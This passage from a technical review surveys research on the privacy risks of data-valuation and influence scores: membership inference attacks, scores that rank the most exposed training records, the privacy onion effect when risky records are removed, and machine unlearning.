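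where δ is a small probability by which the guarantee may fall short. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 10 changes the result by 2 and removing the 3 changes it by a third. With the same noise, the bound for the person with the 10 is therefore six times as large.

*f-INE* (2025), which defines influence with mathematics similar to that of differential privacy, points out that these measured influences describe only one actual dataset. Full differential privacy cannot rely on them, because its noise must cover the largest change that anyone's data could cause in any dataset.

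The largest change that one person's record can make to another's influence score is often much larger than a typical score. In an older version of KNN-Shapley with K = 5, adding one person can change another's value for a test example by up to 1/30. Many values are about one divided by the number of records, or 1/2,000 in a dataset of 2,000. Noise scaled to the largest possible change would then be more than 60 times as large as those values.

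Wang and colleagues avoid this by valuing records for a classifier that uses every training record within a fixed distance of the test example, instead of the nearest K. A record's value then depends on three counts taken over the other records: how many there are, how many lie within the distance, and how many of those have the right label. One person's record can change each count by at most one, however unusual it is. The server adds noise to the counts and computes everyone's values from the same noisy counts, so contributors who pool their values learn nothing extra about anyone else.

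They then flipped the labels of 10% of the records and tested whether low values identified the mislabeled records. On three datasets, with an epsilon of 0.1, the private method reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.93. Adding noise directly to KNN-Shapley gave about 0.5, no better than guessing. A slower version that used random subsamples of the data reached 0.69 to 0.88. The membership attack fell to about 0.5 against the private method with an epsilon of 0.5 or 1.

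This is the best result so far for private data values, but it measures a record's value to a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which may not match its value for training a large neural network. For images and text, a public model must first convert each example into a list of numbers.

Influence scores are harder to protect for neural networks. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, computed scores for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Most were close to zero, around 0.00001 in size, while a few were around 10. To limit the worst-case change in a score, a publisher can cap the gradients used to compute it. A low cap makes the most influential records look like many others, but raising it requires enough noise to hide the ordinary scores. Even with a low cap, the estimated worst-case change was larger than the average score.

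Damping doesn't solve the problem either. If no curvature is negative, a damping term of 0.01 limits the amplification of a gradient to 100 times, which is too loose a bound to be useful. If some curvatures are negative, as they can be in a neural network, damping may not limit the amplification.

Fu and colleagues found a similar problem with Data Shapley values. When they changed one label in a small set of digit images, the largest change in any value was about 1 to 5 times the average value for four of the five estimation methods they tried, and more than 100 times the average for the other. These results come from a single altered label, so the true worst case could be larger.

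TracIn, which compares gradients at saved copies of the model, partly avoids this problem because the other training records affect the result only through those copies. If the developer trained the model with differential privacy, by capping each example's gradient and adding noise at every step, the saved copies are already protected. The developer can then give a contributor the TracIn score for their own record without further reducing other people's privacy.

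This argument fails for influence functions and TRAK, because both also use a matrix computed from the whole training set. It also fails if the developer publishes everyone's TracIn scores, because computing each score requires that person's unprotected record. Wang and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers only what contributors learn from their own values, not the publication of the full list.

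Fu and colleagues tested TracIn on a network with about 600,000 parameters. For each test image, they compared the 100 most influential training images in a model trained with privacy noise and in one trained without it. The two lists shared 52% of their images at an epsilon of 68, which provides almost no privacy guarantee, and 47% at an epsilon of 4. Since much stronger privacy changed the overlap so little, some of the disagreement may come from ordinary variation between training runs. TracIn found mislabelled images nearly as well with privacy noise as without it, so a developer may be able to publish useful warnings about bad data even when the exact ranking is unreliable.

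### Do the results carry over to large models?

Most of this evidence comes from a few thousand records or fewer, and none of it comes from attacks on influence scores for large language models. Only one of the nine membership inference studies that Oksuz and colleagues compare relies mainly on influence scores. The attacker in that study needs access to the model and its training data, which an outsider would rarely have.

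Each record should have less influence in a larger dataset. When Shokri and colleagues increased the size of the training set, the share of records revealed fell, but so slowly that the number of people exposed rose.

Influence scores for large networks also have to be approximated, and the errors could hide some training records. If a network has fitted a record as well as the handwritten zeros in Hammoudeh and Lowd's work, the record's gradient may be too small for it to appear even in the explanation of the network's prediction for that same record.

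But their remedy, dividing each gradient by its length, has the opposite effect on privacy. If a system then scores training examples by gradient dot products, the scores depend only on how closely the gradients' directions match. Because a record's gradient matches itself exactly, every training record would come first in its own explanation, or tie for first, as long as the system uses the label from training. The remedy makes the method better at finding the right examples, but it could also make it easier to prove that a record was in the training data.

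Tools for language models already display training text without using influence scores. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, judged that influence functions would need too much computation for trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), so they built a search tool for the OLMo models. It finds passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the longest ones with the rarest words, and displays up to ten training documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

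A match proves that the text was in the training data. Liu and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the document caused the answer, but this makes little difference for privacy. They also warn that the tool could make personal information easier to find. This risk may be greater because the tool favors rare wording, and names and addresses tend to be rare.

OLMo's training data is public, so OLMoTrace mainly makes existing information easier to find. A company that ran the same tool on private data would be disclosing that data. A user who got the model to repeat a suspected sentence might be able to check whether it was in the training set.

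The absence of a match proves much less than a match does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than did a method that compares sets of small fragments. Methods that compare fragments would help programmers find the origin of copied code, but on private data they could also expose text that someone had lightly edited to disguise it.

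### What each safeguard protects

A limit on queries protects against reconstruction, which took millions of queries for Dog/Fish. It does little for someone whose record an attacker already holds, because one query can be enough to prove membership. Oksuz and colleagues also describe attackers whom a limit doesn't affect, because they obtain an explanation that a service produced for another person, after that person shared it or someone stole it.

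The service could let people ask only about their own records. This would stop a stranger from testing whether a neighbour was in the dataset. But a patient who asked about their own prediction would still see other patients' records in the explanation.

Redaction is meant to make those records safe to display. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires a redacted medical image to be understandable to a person, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the evidence that explains the prediction. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, trained a network to separate the features that identify a patient from those that show disease. The network then replaces the patient's identity with an artificial one. The resulting images looked realistic and kept their medical content.

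This kind of redaction can keep a doctor from recognizing a stranger's face or scan. It is less certain to stop an attacker who has the original image, because the medical content that makes the explanation useful may also be distinctive enough to match the redacted image to the original.

Aggregation hides individual scores in a total or mean. For example, a hospital might receive one payment for all its patients' records, so no patient's score is visible. But two accurate aggregates can reveal one person's score. If a publisher reports a mean of 4 for four people and later a mean of 2 for the three who remain, anyone can work out that the fourth person's score was 4 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 10.

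Noise with a formal guarantee protects against such comparisons, but each release uses up some of the protection. Under the simplest accounting rule, the epsilons add up, so 100 separate releases with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 10. Wang and colleagues limit this loss by computing all contributors' values from the same noisy counts. A developer who answers new questions every day cannot reuse one set of counts.

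No amount of noise in the influence scores can make displaying a real training record private. If the record were not in the dataset, the probability of displaying it would be zero. The basic definition of differential privacy then requires that probability to be zero even when the record is in the dataset, whatever the value of epsilon. The version with δ allows only a tiny probability. An owner who wants a formal guarantee would have to display something else, such as public examples or synthetic ones generated with differential privacy.

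## Can influence scores pick out the people most exposed to privacy attacks?

A few people in a training set are usually much easier to identify than the rest. Some scores can find many of them without the hundreds of extra training runs that a likelihood-ratio attack needs. The best results so far come from small image classifiers, and results for text are much weaker. Self-influence computed over a whole network does worse than scores that take less compute. How much a record improves predictions for other people is also a poor predictor of its exposure.

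### Why some records are more exposed

Vitaly Feldman's 2020 paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?* gave an influential explanation of why models memorize training examples. Large datasets tend to contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photos of robins and one photo each of 500 rare species. A model can learn to recognize any one robin from the other 999. But with only one photo of a rare species, the training algorithm can't distinguish a mistake from the only example of something that will appear again. If the model doesn't memorize the photo, it will probably get the next bird of that species wrong. One rare species hardly affects overall accuracy, but together the 500 photos make up a third of the collection. The most accurate model therefore has to memorize many one-off examples, and it will memorize some mistakes along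 with them.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021), in *SHAPR*, write Feldman's memorization score for record $i$ as

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Big|\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i]\Big|.$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $A$ is the training algorithm, and $f$ is a model it produces, which varies from run to run. Suppose 95% of models trained with a photo of a rare bird name the bird correctly, but only 20% of models trained without that photo do. The photo's score is then 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For a photo of a robin, both figures might be 99%, which gives a score of 0.

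This score helps to explain who is exposed, but using it to find them takes a lot of compute because estimating it requires many training runs, as the likelihood-ratio attack does.

A ranking that takes little compute would help both attackers and defenders. An attacker with time to investigate only a few people could start at the top of the list. An auditor could test a model's privacy on the same records, since a random sample of 100 records contains on average only one of the most exposed 1%. The model's owner could give those records extra protection. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) propose their ranking for audits and for training in which the strength of privacy protection varies between records. They advise against simply deleting the top records, because deletion often exposes others.

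### Value, self-influence and attack success

Discussions of risk often treat three different quantities as one. A record's influence on others is its effect on predictions for other people, which data valuation measures. Its self-influence is its effect on the model's loss on that same record. Attack success is how often a real attack identifies the record.

These measures can rank the same records in three different orders, as an invented example with three bird photos shows. The example assumes that each photo's loss follows a bell curve across training runs, with the same spread whether or not the photo is in the training set. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate sets a cutoff 2.33 standard deviations below the photo's average loss in models trained without it, and concludes that the photo was in the training set if its loss falls below that cutoff.

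| Photo | Reduction in total loss on other photos | Self-influence | Standard deviation of its loss between runs | Chance that the attack finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten clear photos of a species | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3% |
| The only photo of a rare species | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 95% |
| A blurred photo with a doubtful label | −2 | 3 | 3 | 9% |

The clear photo is the most valuable and the blurred one has the highest self-influence, but the rare one is by far the most exposed. Training on the blurred photo lowers its loss by 3, but its loss already varies by that much between runs, so the attacker learns little from a low loss. The rare photo's loss falls by 1, but that is four times its usual variation.

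### Self-influence as a membership attack

An attacker who has a model's parameters can estimate self-influence for any record, whether or not it was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, Cohen and Giryes (2022) used these estimates to attack image classifiers. The attacker predicts that an image was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly and its self-influence estimate lies in a narrow band around zero. The attacker sets the ends of the band using images whose membership is already known.

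Training shrinks the gradients of the records it fits, and the self-influence estimates shrink with them, which also explains Hammoudeh and Lowd's result with handwritten zeros. An image that the model never saw can still have a large gradient. A near-zero estimate is therefore evidence that an image was in the training set, even though memorized records are supposed to have high self-influence. The estimate doesn't measure how much the model depends on that image.

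Cohen and Giryes tested three types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain small photographs in 10, 100 and 200 classes respectively. The results below are for ResNet18 networks trained on 25,000 images. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the members an attack classifies correctly and the non-members it classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Members found | Non-members wrongly accused | Balanced accuracy | Best of three older attacks |
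|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 45% | 78% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 10% | 95% | 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 7% | 96% | 98% |

These networks were easy to attack. The Tiny ImageNet network classified every training image correctly but only 25% of new ones, so guessing that every correctly classified image was in the training set would give a balanced accuracy of 88%. The attack's false positives are also a serious problem if members are rare. If one candidate in 100 was in the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack would wrongly label about 44 images as members for each member it found.

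Cohen and Giryes did not compare their attack with the standard method, the likelihood-ratio attack, and reported no true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Their results therefore do not show whether self-influence is better or worse than the likelihood-ratio attack at identifying a few people with confidence.

Random cropping and flipping of the training images weakened the attack, because the model no longer trained on the exact image that the attacker tests. Averaging the estimate over similar crops and flips restored much of the attack's accuracy, to 66% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100. Differential privacy was a better defence. Cohen and Giryes found that it reduced the attack's balanced accuracy to between 51% and 53% even with an epsilon of 50, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee, but it also made the models much less accurate. Setting the band took almost five hours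 on Tiny ImageNet. Testing each image then took under a second, or 16 seconds with averaging.

### Ranking records from one trained model

Finding the most exposed members is a different task from detecting membership, and a record's loss alone is a poor guide to how exposed a member is. Suppose a model predicts each person's outcome $y$ as θ times an input $x$. Three people have $x=1$ and $y=1$, and a fourth has $x=3$ and $y=7$. The best fit, θ = 2, misses every outcome by 1, so all four people have the same loss, 0.5.

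They differ in leverage, $h$, which measures how much the model's prediction for a person changes with that person's own outcome. In this model, it is the person's $x^2$ divided by the sum of everyone's $x^2$. If the model's error on a person is $e$, the influence function estimates self-influence as $e^2h$. The Newton step, which uses only the curvature of the remaining data, gives $e^2h/(1-h)$.

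| Person | Loss | Leverage | Influence-function estimate | Newton-step estimate | Actual rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first three | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| The fourth | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 7.5 |

Removing the fourth person changes the best fit from 2 to 1. This raises the loss on that person about 79 times as much as removing one of the others raises the loss on the person removed. Both estimates are far too low for the fourth person, but they still rank that person first.

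Dorseuil and colleagues proved a related result for linear regression on normally distributed data. On average, training on a person's record lowers the loss on that record by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2\bar h/(n-p)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the person's outcome lies from the true relationship, $\bar h$ is how unusual their inputs are, $n$ is the number of records and $p$ is the number of inputs. The most exposed people have unusual inputs and outcomes that are hard to predict, and everyone's exposure falls as the dataset grows.

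The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply the same formulas to that layer alone. This takes one trained model and no shadow models. To test the scores, they trained 200 shadow models for each task and measured how often the likelihood-ratio attack was right about each record. They checked how many of the most exposed 1% of training records were in the top 5% when ranked by the last-layer scores. A random ranking would put 5% of them there.

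| Data and model | Found by last-layer Newton score | Found by loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, pre-trained network with a new last layer | 90% | 74% |
| California house prices, small network | 75% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 63% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 37% | 24% |
| Energy use of buildings, small network | 33% | 13% |
| Film-review sentences, small BERT model, all layers trained | 29% | 28% |
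| ImageNet-100 photographs, ResNet-50 | 18% | 22% |
| California house prices, linear (ridge) regression | 13% | 12% |
| Film-review sentences, larger BERT model, only last layer trained | 8% | 11% |

For the blood cell images, a list of 200 out of 4,000 would contain about 36 of the 40 most exposed. Such a list would be very useful to an auditor or an attacker. But for the two language models, the score was hardly better than the loss or slightly worse. Both models are tiny by current standards. The energy figure comes from at most seven highly exposed records and varied widely between models.

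Some of the low figures may be due to the test rather than the scores. If the attack does little better than guessing on almost everyone, chance largely decides who is in the most exposed 1%. This could explain the result for linear regression, where the theory should work best. The score did much better at the very top of that ranking. Its top 0.1% contained 36% of the most exposed 0.1%, compared with 6% for the loss.

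ImageNet-100 has the opposite problem, which is that a large share of its images were exposed. The attack was right 83% of the time on average. Some of the networks had fitted almost all their training images, so the errors used to compute the score were very small. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest this as one reason the score failed. They also used a compressed approximation of the curvature on this dataset, which may have made the ranking worse.

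Dorseuil and colleagues also computed self-influence for the whole network on two tasks. On CIFAR-10, the top 1% of records by this score included only 15% of the most exposed 1%, compared with 26% for the last-layer score and 17% for the loss. It also took more than two hours per model instead of 30 seconds. Over all records, however, its rank correlation with attack success was slightly higher than the last-layer score's (0.82 against 0.81). Whole-network self-influence can therefore rank records well overall and still miss most of those at greatest risk. The calculation needed very heavy damping to work at all, which may partly explain why it missed them.

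This supports scepticism about standard influence functions, but the last-layer results show that a restricted version can still be useful. It can score a record before the model's owner trains on it. For CIFAR-10 images outside the training set, the 5% ranked highest included 79% of the most exposed 1%. Before adding a patient's record to a dataset, a hospital could use such a score to decide whether the record needs extra protection.

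Computing the scores is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 shadow models. Most of this advantage disappears if an auditor confirms the results with the full attack, because the shadow models must then be trained anyway. On CIFAR-10, that training took 13 hours, while running the attacks and collecting statistics took 20 minutes. Checking only a short list would save only some of the 20 minutes.

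### Using the loss history

A developer can often do better by tracking each example's loss during training. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) score each example by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its losses, measured once per epoch (a full pass through the training data).

Suppose two photos end a 100-epoch training run with a loss of 0.05. The first is typical and reaches that loss by epoch 10, so the 25th and 75th percentiles of its loss over training are both 0.05, and its score, the difference between them, is 0. The second is unusual and stays at a loss of 2 until epoch 70, when the model memorizes it. Its percentiles are 0.05 and 2, so its score is 1.95. The final loss can't distinguish the two photos, and the final gradients may be tiny for both.

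Pollock and colleagues trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran a likelihood-ratio attack on it using 256 shadow models. They counted an image as vulnerable if the attack identified it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Of the 250 images with the highest scores, 92% were vulnerable, compared with 21% of the 250 with the highest final loss and about 10% of all the training images. The share of top-scoring images that were vulnerable was 97% on CIFAR-100 and 79% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10.

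They also compared two kinds of outlier, both with high loss early in training. The attack identified 29% of the outliers that the model eventually fitted well and 12% of those it still fitted badly at the end, compared with 5% of images on average. The most exposed records can therefore have very low final losses, so self-influence estimates based on final gradients are likely to miss them, as they missed Hammoudeh and Lowd's zeros.

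The method adds almost nothing to training time, or about 20% if the developer alters images during training and must compute separate losses for the originals. The likelihood-ratio attack identified about 93% of the images vulnerable to at least one of three attacks, so the other attacks mostly threatened the same images.

These are the best results for any of the rankings that need little compute, but Pollock and colleagues did not test their method on text or compare it with the last-layer score. They also tested whether an attack identifies a record in one particular model, whereas Dorseuil and colleagues average over many models and argue that one model gives too little information about a record's general exposure. The loss history also requires repeated passes through the data. A language model that sees most documents only once would leave no such history unless the developer tested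 the documents on saved copies of the model, which would take more compute. The score also only ranks records and gives no cutoff below which a record is safe.

### Are valuable records more exposed?

If the most valuable records were also the most exposed, the people a data market owed the most would face the greatest risk, and a developer could use one set of scores for both payment and privacy. The evidence that valuable records are more exposed is mixed, partly because studies use different attacks.

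Duddu and colleagues proposed using Data Shapley values as privacy scores. They compute the values with KNN-Shapley, comparing records by the model's outputs, and flag a training record as exposed if its total value over all test records is positive.

On ten datasets, this method flagged 89% to 100% of the training records that a likelihood-ratio attack identified, but it also flagged many others. For a dataset of credit-card customers, the published figures imply that the attack identified about 47% of the flagged records. If the attack also identified about 47% of all records, a rule that flagged everyone would do just as well. High coverage alone therefore doesn't show that the score can pick out the most exposed people.

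In a separate test, Duddu and colleagues concluded that influence functions and TracIn were much worse than their Shapley score at flagging the records that an attack identified. On a dataset of people's location check-ins, the Shapley score flagged 87% of these records, influence functions 48% and TracIn 20%. But they averaged each record's influence over the test records, so they measured its influence on other records, not its self-influence. They also used zero as the cutoff for flagging records, and on five of the ten datasets influence functions flagged close to half of the identified records, about as many as random guessing would. Their attack was an older one based on the model's confidence, not the likelihood-ratio attack. The results are good evidence against using average influence on other records as a privacy score, but not against using self-influence.

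Wen, Backes and Zhang, in *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, also found that valuable records were more exposed. They ranked training images by KNN-Shapley value and attacked ResNet18 models. On CIFAR-10, at a 1% false-positive rate, the true-positive rate was 10.2 times as high for high-value images as for low-value ones. High-value images also tended to have lower losses and to be farther from the model's decision boundary.

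One of Wen and colleagues' attacks treats distance from the decision boundary as a sign of membership. An easy, typical image may be far from the boundary even if the model never trained on it, so a single cutoff can mistake typical images for members. The likelihood-ratio attack is designed to avoid this mistake. Wen and colleagues improved their attack by adjusting it for each record's importance, which suggests that a single cutoff was a poor fit. They found no significant difference between high- and low-value images in attacks that infer a hidden attribute or reconstruct training data, so the link between an image's value and its exposure doesn't extend to every privacy risk.

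The studies also directly disagree about outliers. Duddu and colleagues treat a record with a negative value as relatively safe, because the model has not learned it well and its high loss makes it look like a non-member. In Dorseuil and colleagues' regression analysis, a badly predicted record with unusual inputs is among the most exposed. Pollock and colleagues' results favour Dorseuil and colleagues' view, since even the outliers that the model fitted badly were more exposed than average. Duddu and colleagues concede that their score fails for backdoor examples. A model must memorize these examples, but they can reduce its accuracy and so have low values.

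*WaKA* separates value from exposure more clearly. Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, in *WaKA*, consider every nearest-neighbour classifier that someone could build from subsets of the training data. For a chosen example, the loss is the share of the $k$ nearest neighbours with a different label. The score compares the distribution of this loss when a record is available with its distribution when the record is not:

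$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l}\left|F_{\text{with}}(l)-F_{\text{without}}(l)\right|,$$

where $F(l)$ is the probability that the loss is at most $l$. With $k=2$, the possible losses are 0, 0.5 and 1. If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the record, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without it, the values of $F$ differ by 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The score is therefore 0.3/2 = 0.15, which here equals the change in average loss.

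The score measures a training record's value to others if the chosen example is a test record, and something close to self-influence if the example is the training record itself. Mesana and colleagues tested both on six datasets of tables, text and images, and found that the self-directed score correlated more strongly with attack success than the record's contribution to general accuracy. A version designed as an attack needed no shadow models and performed about as well as the likelihood-ratio attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers. For images and text, a neural network must first convert the data into lists of numbers, and a ranking of records for the nearest-neighbour classifier that uses those numbers may not hold for the network itself.

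Value and exposure therefore overlap, but a score used to set payments can't replace one that measures privacy risk. A record that helps with many other people's predictions may still be one the model could easily have done without, and a person may be easy to identify even if their record is worth little to anyone else.

### Who can compute each score

Most of these scores need information that normally only the model's owner has. The studies measure agreement with the likelihood-ratio attack in different ways, so the figures below cannot be used to rank the methods.

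| Score | What it needs | Agreement with the likelihood-ratio attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization score | The training data and many models trained with and without each record | Not a cheap predictor, because it needs the same kind of models as the attack | Usually hundreds of training runs or more |
| Whole-network self-influence, tested by Dorseuil and colleagues | Parameters and training data | Its top 1% contained 15% of the most exposed 1% on CIFAR-10 | Over two hours for a small network |
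| Last-layer score, Dorseuil and colleagues | Last-layer parameters and training data | Its top 5% contained 8% to 90% of the most exposed 1% | Seconds to minutes |
| Loss history, Pollock and colleagues | Each record's loss throughout training | 92% of its top 250 were vulnerable on CIFAR-10 | Almost none, or about 20% more training time |
| Shapley score, Duddu and colleagues | The model's outputs for all training and test records | Flagged 89% to 100% of identified records, with many false alarms | 2 to 92 minutes |
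| *WaKA*, Mesana and colleagues | The training data, and a network to convert images or text | Stronger for the self-directed score than for value to others | One nearest-neighbour model |

The owner has a clear advantage, especially with the loss history, which an outsider cannot record. But an attacker may not need the owner's exact scores. Dorseuil and colleagues designed their scores to measure how exposed a record is across many possible training runs, and that exposure depends largely on how unusual the record is among similar data. An attacker with similar data could train a proxy model and might get much the same ranking. None of these studies tests how well a ranking carries over from a proxy to a different kind of model, so the risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

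The owner's list is also sensitive because it is computed from private records and names the people an attacker would most like to find. If the owner tells contributors their own risk scores, each score may reveal something about the other records in the dataset. Wang and colleagues' attack exploited this kind of leak in data values.

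## Does removing high-risk records protect privacy?

Removing high-risk records protects the people removed, but it can expose others who had been safe. In the best-known experiment, removal reduced an attack's success by a little more than half, rather than the more than 90% expected from simple arithmetic. Deleting a record after training is harder because the available guarantees mostly cover simple models, and someone who kept the old model may be able to identify the deleted person by comparing it with the new one.

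### The case for removal

Attacks succeed mostly on a small share of unusual records. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, using a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 non-members. The attack identified 1.5% of members overall but only 0.1% of those outside the most exposed tenth, so that tenth accounted for about 94% of the successful identifications.

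This suggests a simple defence. The owner ranks the records by risk, perhaps with one of the scores from the previous section, drops the top tenth, and trains on the rest without added noise. If the model already exists, the owner can try unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. Some exposed people may also ask for their own records to be removed. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and learning from an audit that they are at risk is a good reason to use it.

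### The privacy onion effect

Carlini and colleagues tested this defence. They trained 200,000 small models, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and measured how often the attack was right about each image. They then dropped the 5,000 images that were easiest to attack, most of them atypical or mislabelled, trained new models on the remaining 45,000, and ran the attack again.

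| Data used to train the models | Images attacked | Share of members identified |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| All 50,000 images | The 45,000 less exposed | 0.1% |
| Only the 45,000 less exposed | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

After the high-risk images were removed, the attack identified six times as many of the remaining images as before. For a training set of 50,000, it would identify about 750 members before the removal and 270 after it, but only about 45 of the remaining members would have been identifiable before. Removal therefore prevented roughly 700 identifications and caused about 225 new ones. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed records reveals another. Removal also had a much smaller effect than predicted on CIFAR-100.

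They ruled out several other explanations:

- **Measurement error:** two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
- **A smaller dataset:** removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Spare capacity:** a model might use the room freed by the removed images to memorize others. But adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, which should have filled that room, did not make the remaining images safer.
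- **Removing too many at once:** dropping 100 images at a time and measuring the risk again after each round gave almost the same result.

### How a safe record becomes an outlier

A record is less exposed if similar records would lead the model to much the same prediction without it. Suppose five people report the values 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, and a model predicts their mean, 5. The self-influence of the 10 is 7.0 and that of the 9 is 4.5. If the owner drops the 10, the mean falls to 3.75 and the self-influence of the 9 rises to 10.7, above the 10's original 7.0. The self-influence of the other three values falls, so the removal harms only the person who reported 9, the value closest to the one removed.

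Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. They chose a target image and, for every other image, calculated the attack's average accuracy on the target across the models trained without that other image. This is a kind of influence score that measures one record's effect on another's privacy. They then removed the 25 images whose absence helped the attack most. The table shows the attack's average accuracy for three groups of ten targets, where guessing would give 50%.

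| Targets | Before | After removing 25 chosen images |
|---|---|---|
| Images that the main experiment had exposed most | 71% | 82% |
| Random images | 67% | 71% |
| Images that had been almost perfectly safe | 51% | 57% |

Removing all 5,000 outliers had raised the accuracy for the first group to 90%, so 25 images accounted for more than half of the effect. But these ten targets were the worst cases, and the results for random images suggest most people would lose much less protection.

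The experiment also suggests an attack in which someone arranges the deletion of records that protect a target. An attacker would gain little by contributing such records and then withdrawing them, since this would only return the target to their original level of risk. But an audit done before the withdrawal would make the target look safer than they would be afterward. To raise the target's risk above its original level, the attacker would need to get other people's records deleted.

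### Later tests of the effect

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how removing one person's record can expose someone else. The classifier gives each person the label of the most similar training record, so someone in the training data always gets the label from their own record. If the next closest record has the same label, the classifier would give the same answer without them, and an attacker learns nothing. But if the person behind that second record has it deleted, and the next closest record has a different label, the answer depends on whether the first person is in the data. An attacker who knows the other records can then always tell.

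Mesana and colleagues repeated the removal experiment with nearest-neighbour classifiers. They removed the 10% of records with the highest self-directed scores, then attacked the rest. In a separate test, they removed the 10% that contributed most to predictions for other people. The table gives the share of members identified at a 5% false-positive rate for a one-neighbour classifier.

| Dataset | All records | Riskiest 10% removed | Most valuable 10% removed |
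|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 37% | 8% | 15% |
| Adult (census records) | 22% | 13% | 22% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 15% | 14% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 22% | 28% | 39% |

Mesana and colleagues conclude that removing high-risk records lowers overall risk by less than expected. This fits the bank and census data, but on CIFAR-10 the attack did better on the remaining records than it had on the full dataset. One likely reason is that risk was more widely spread in CIFAR-10 than in the bank data, where the attack was close to guessing for about 70% of records. Removing valuable records was usually worse for privacy than removing risky ones, probably because the records that help most with predictions about other people also keep those people from standing out.

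The bank result suggests that Dorseuil and colleagues go too far in calling removal "not an option", but an owner can't assume that another dataset will behave the same way. The owner could try to predict the harm before removing records. For each remaining record, Mesana and colleagues added up the effects of the removed neighbours on its self-directed score. Records with large predicted increases tended to become easier to attack, and those with predicted decreases safer. The researchers tested this only on nearest-neighbour classifiers.

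Studies disagree about whether unlearning exposes the people whose records remain. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found that an older membership attack was more accurate on the remaining records afterwards. *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) found almost no change in attack success after deleting between 1% and 10% of the data in up to ten rounds, with small increases under the heaviest deletion. It split the training data into 5 to 20 shards with a separate model for each, so only the models affected by a deletion had to be retrained.

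*UNO* (2025) also found little evidence of extra leakage when image-generating models unlearned whole classes of pictures.

These null results are weaker evidence against the onion effect than they seem. *UNO* used a loss-based attack, which can miss the most exposed records. Removing a whole class also leaves few close neighbours to expose. The ransomware figures are averages, which can hide large changes for a few records. Carlini and colleagues also found no increase in risk when they removed random images, so deletions that aren't concentrated among outliers may do little harm.

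### Who bears the cost in accuracy

Removing the 5,000 most exposed images reduced the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' models by at most two percentage points. Accuracy may fall much more for the people most like those removed. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found 1,015 pairs of CIFAR-100 images in which memorizing the training image raised the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image.

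They then removed the training images in these pairs and retrained the model 100 times. Average accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 dependent test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, while on the other 91% of the test set it fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

The experiment selected the test images that should suffer most, which partly explains the large loss on them. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicate photos, which make some of the dependence artificial. But more than 80% of the influence scores were below the level at which near-duplicates dominated, and most of the image pairs with these lower scores showed similar objects in unrelated photos. If the rare records belonged to patients with an unusual disease, removing them would protect those patients but make the model worse for future patients with the same disease.

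### Deleting a record after training

Retraining without a record removes its direct effect on the model but may take weeks for a large one. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, instead used influence estimation to update the finished model. To delete an example $z$, they change the parameters to

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+H_{\text{rest}}^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

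where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the curvature of the total loss on the remaining data. This is a Newton step, which jumps to the point where the loss would be lowest if the curvature stayed constant.

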